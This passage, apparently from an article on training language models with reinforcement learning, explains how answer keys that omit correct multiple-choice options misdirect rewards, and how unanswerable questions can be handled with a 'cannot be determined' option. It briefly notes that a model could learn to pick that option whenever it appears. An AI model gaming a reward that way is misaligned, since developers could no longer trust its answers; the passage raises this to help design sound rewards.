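If two options are correct, the checker can accept both. Suppose B and C are right, and eight rollouts choose C six times, B once and A once. If the key lists only B, the six C rollouts get negative advantages. If the checker accepts both, the B and C rollouts each get about +0.38 and the A rollout gets −2.65, so training discourages only the wrong answer. Marking all the correct options need not take much extra time, since the doctors in Saab and colleagues' study already marked every option they considered appropriate. In the mathematics set that Zhu and Kang cleaned, GPT-5 Pro found that 9.0% of the problems had correct answers missing from the key.

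Some questions have no correct option or lack an image or test result needed to answer them. A developer can drop these questions or reward the model for answering "cannot be determined", as Ye and colleagues did with "unknown". In a multiple-choice set, that option would also have to appear on sound questions, where choosing it earns no reward. Otherwise the model could learn to pick it whenever it appears.
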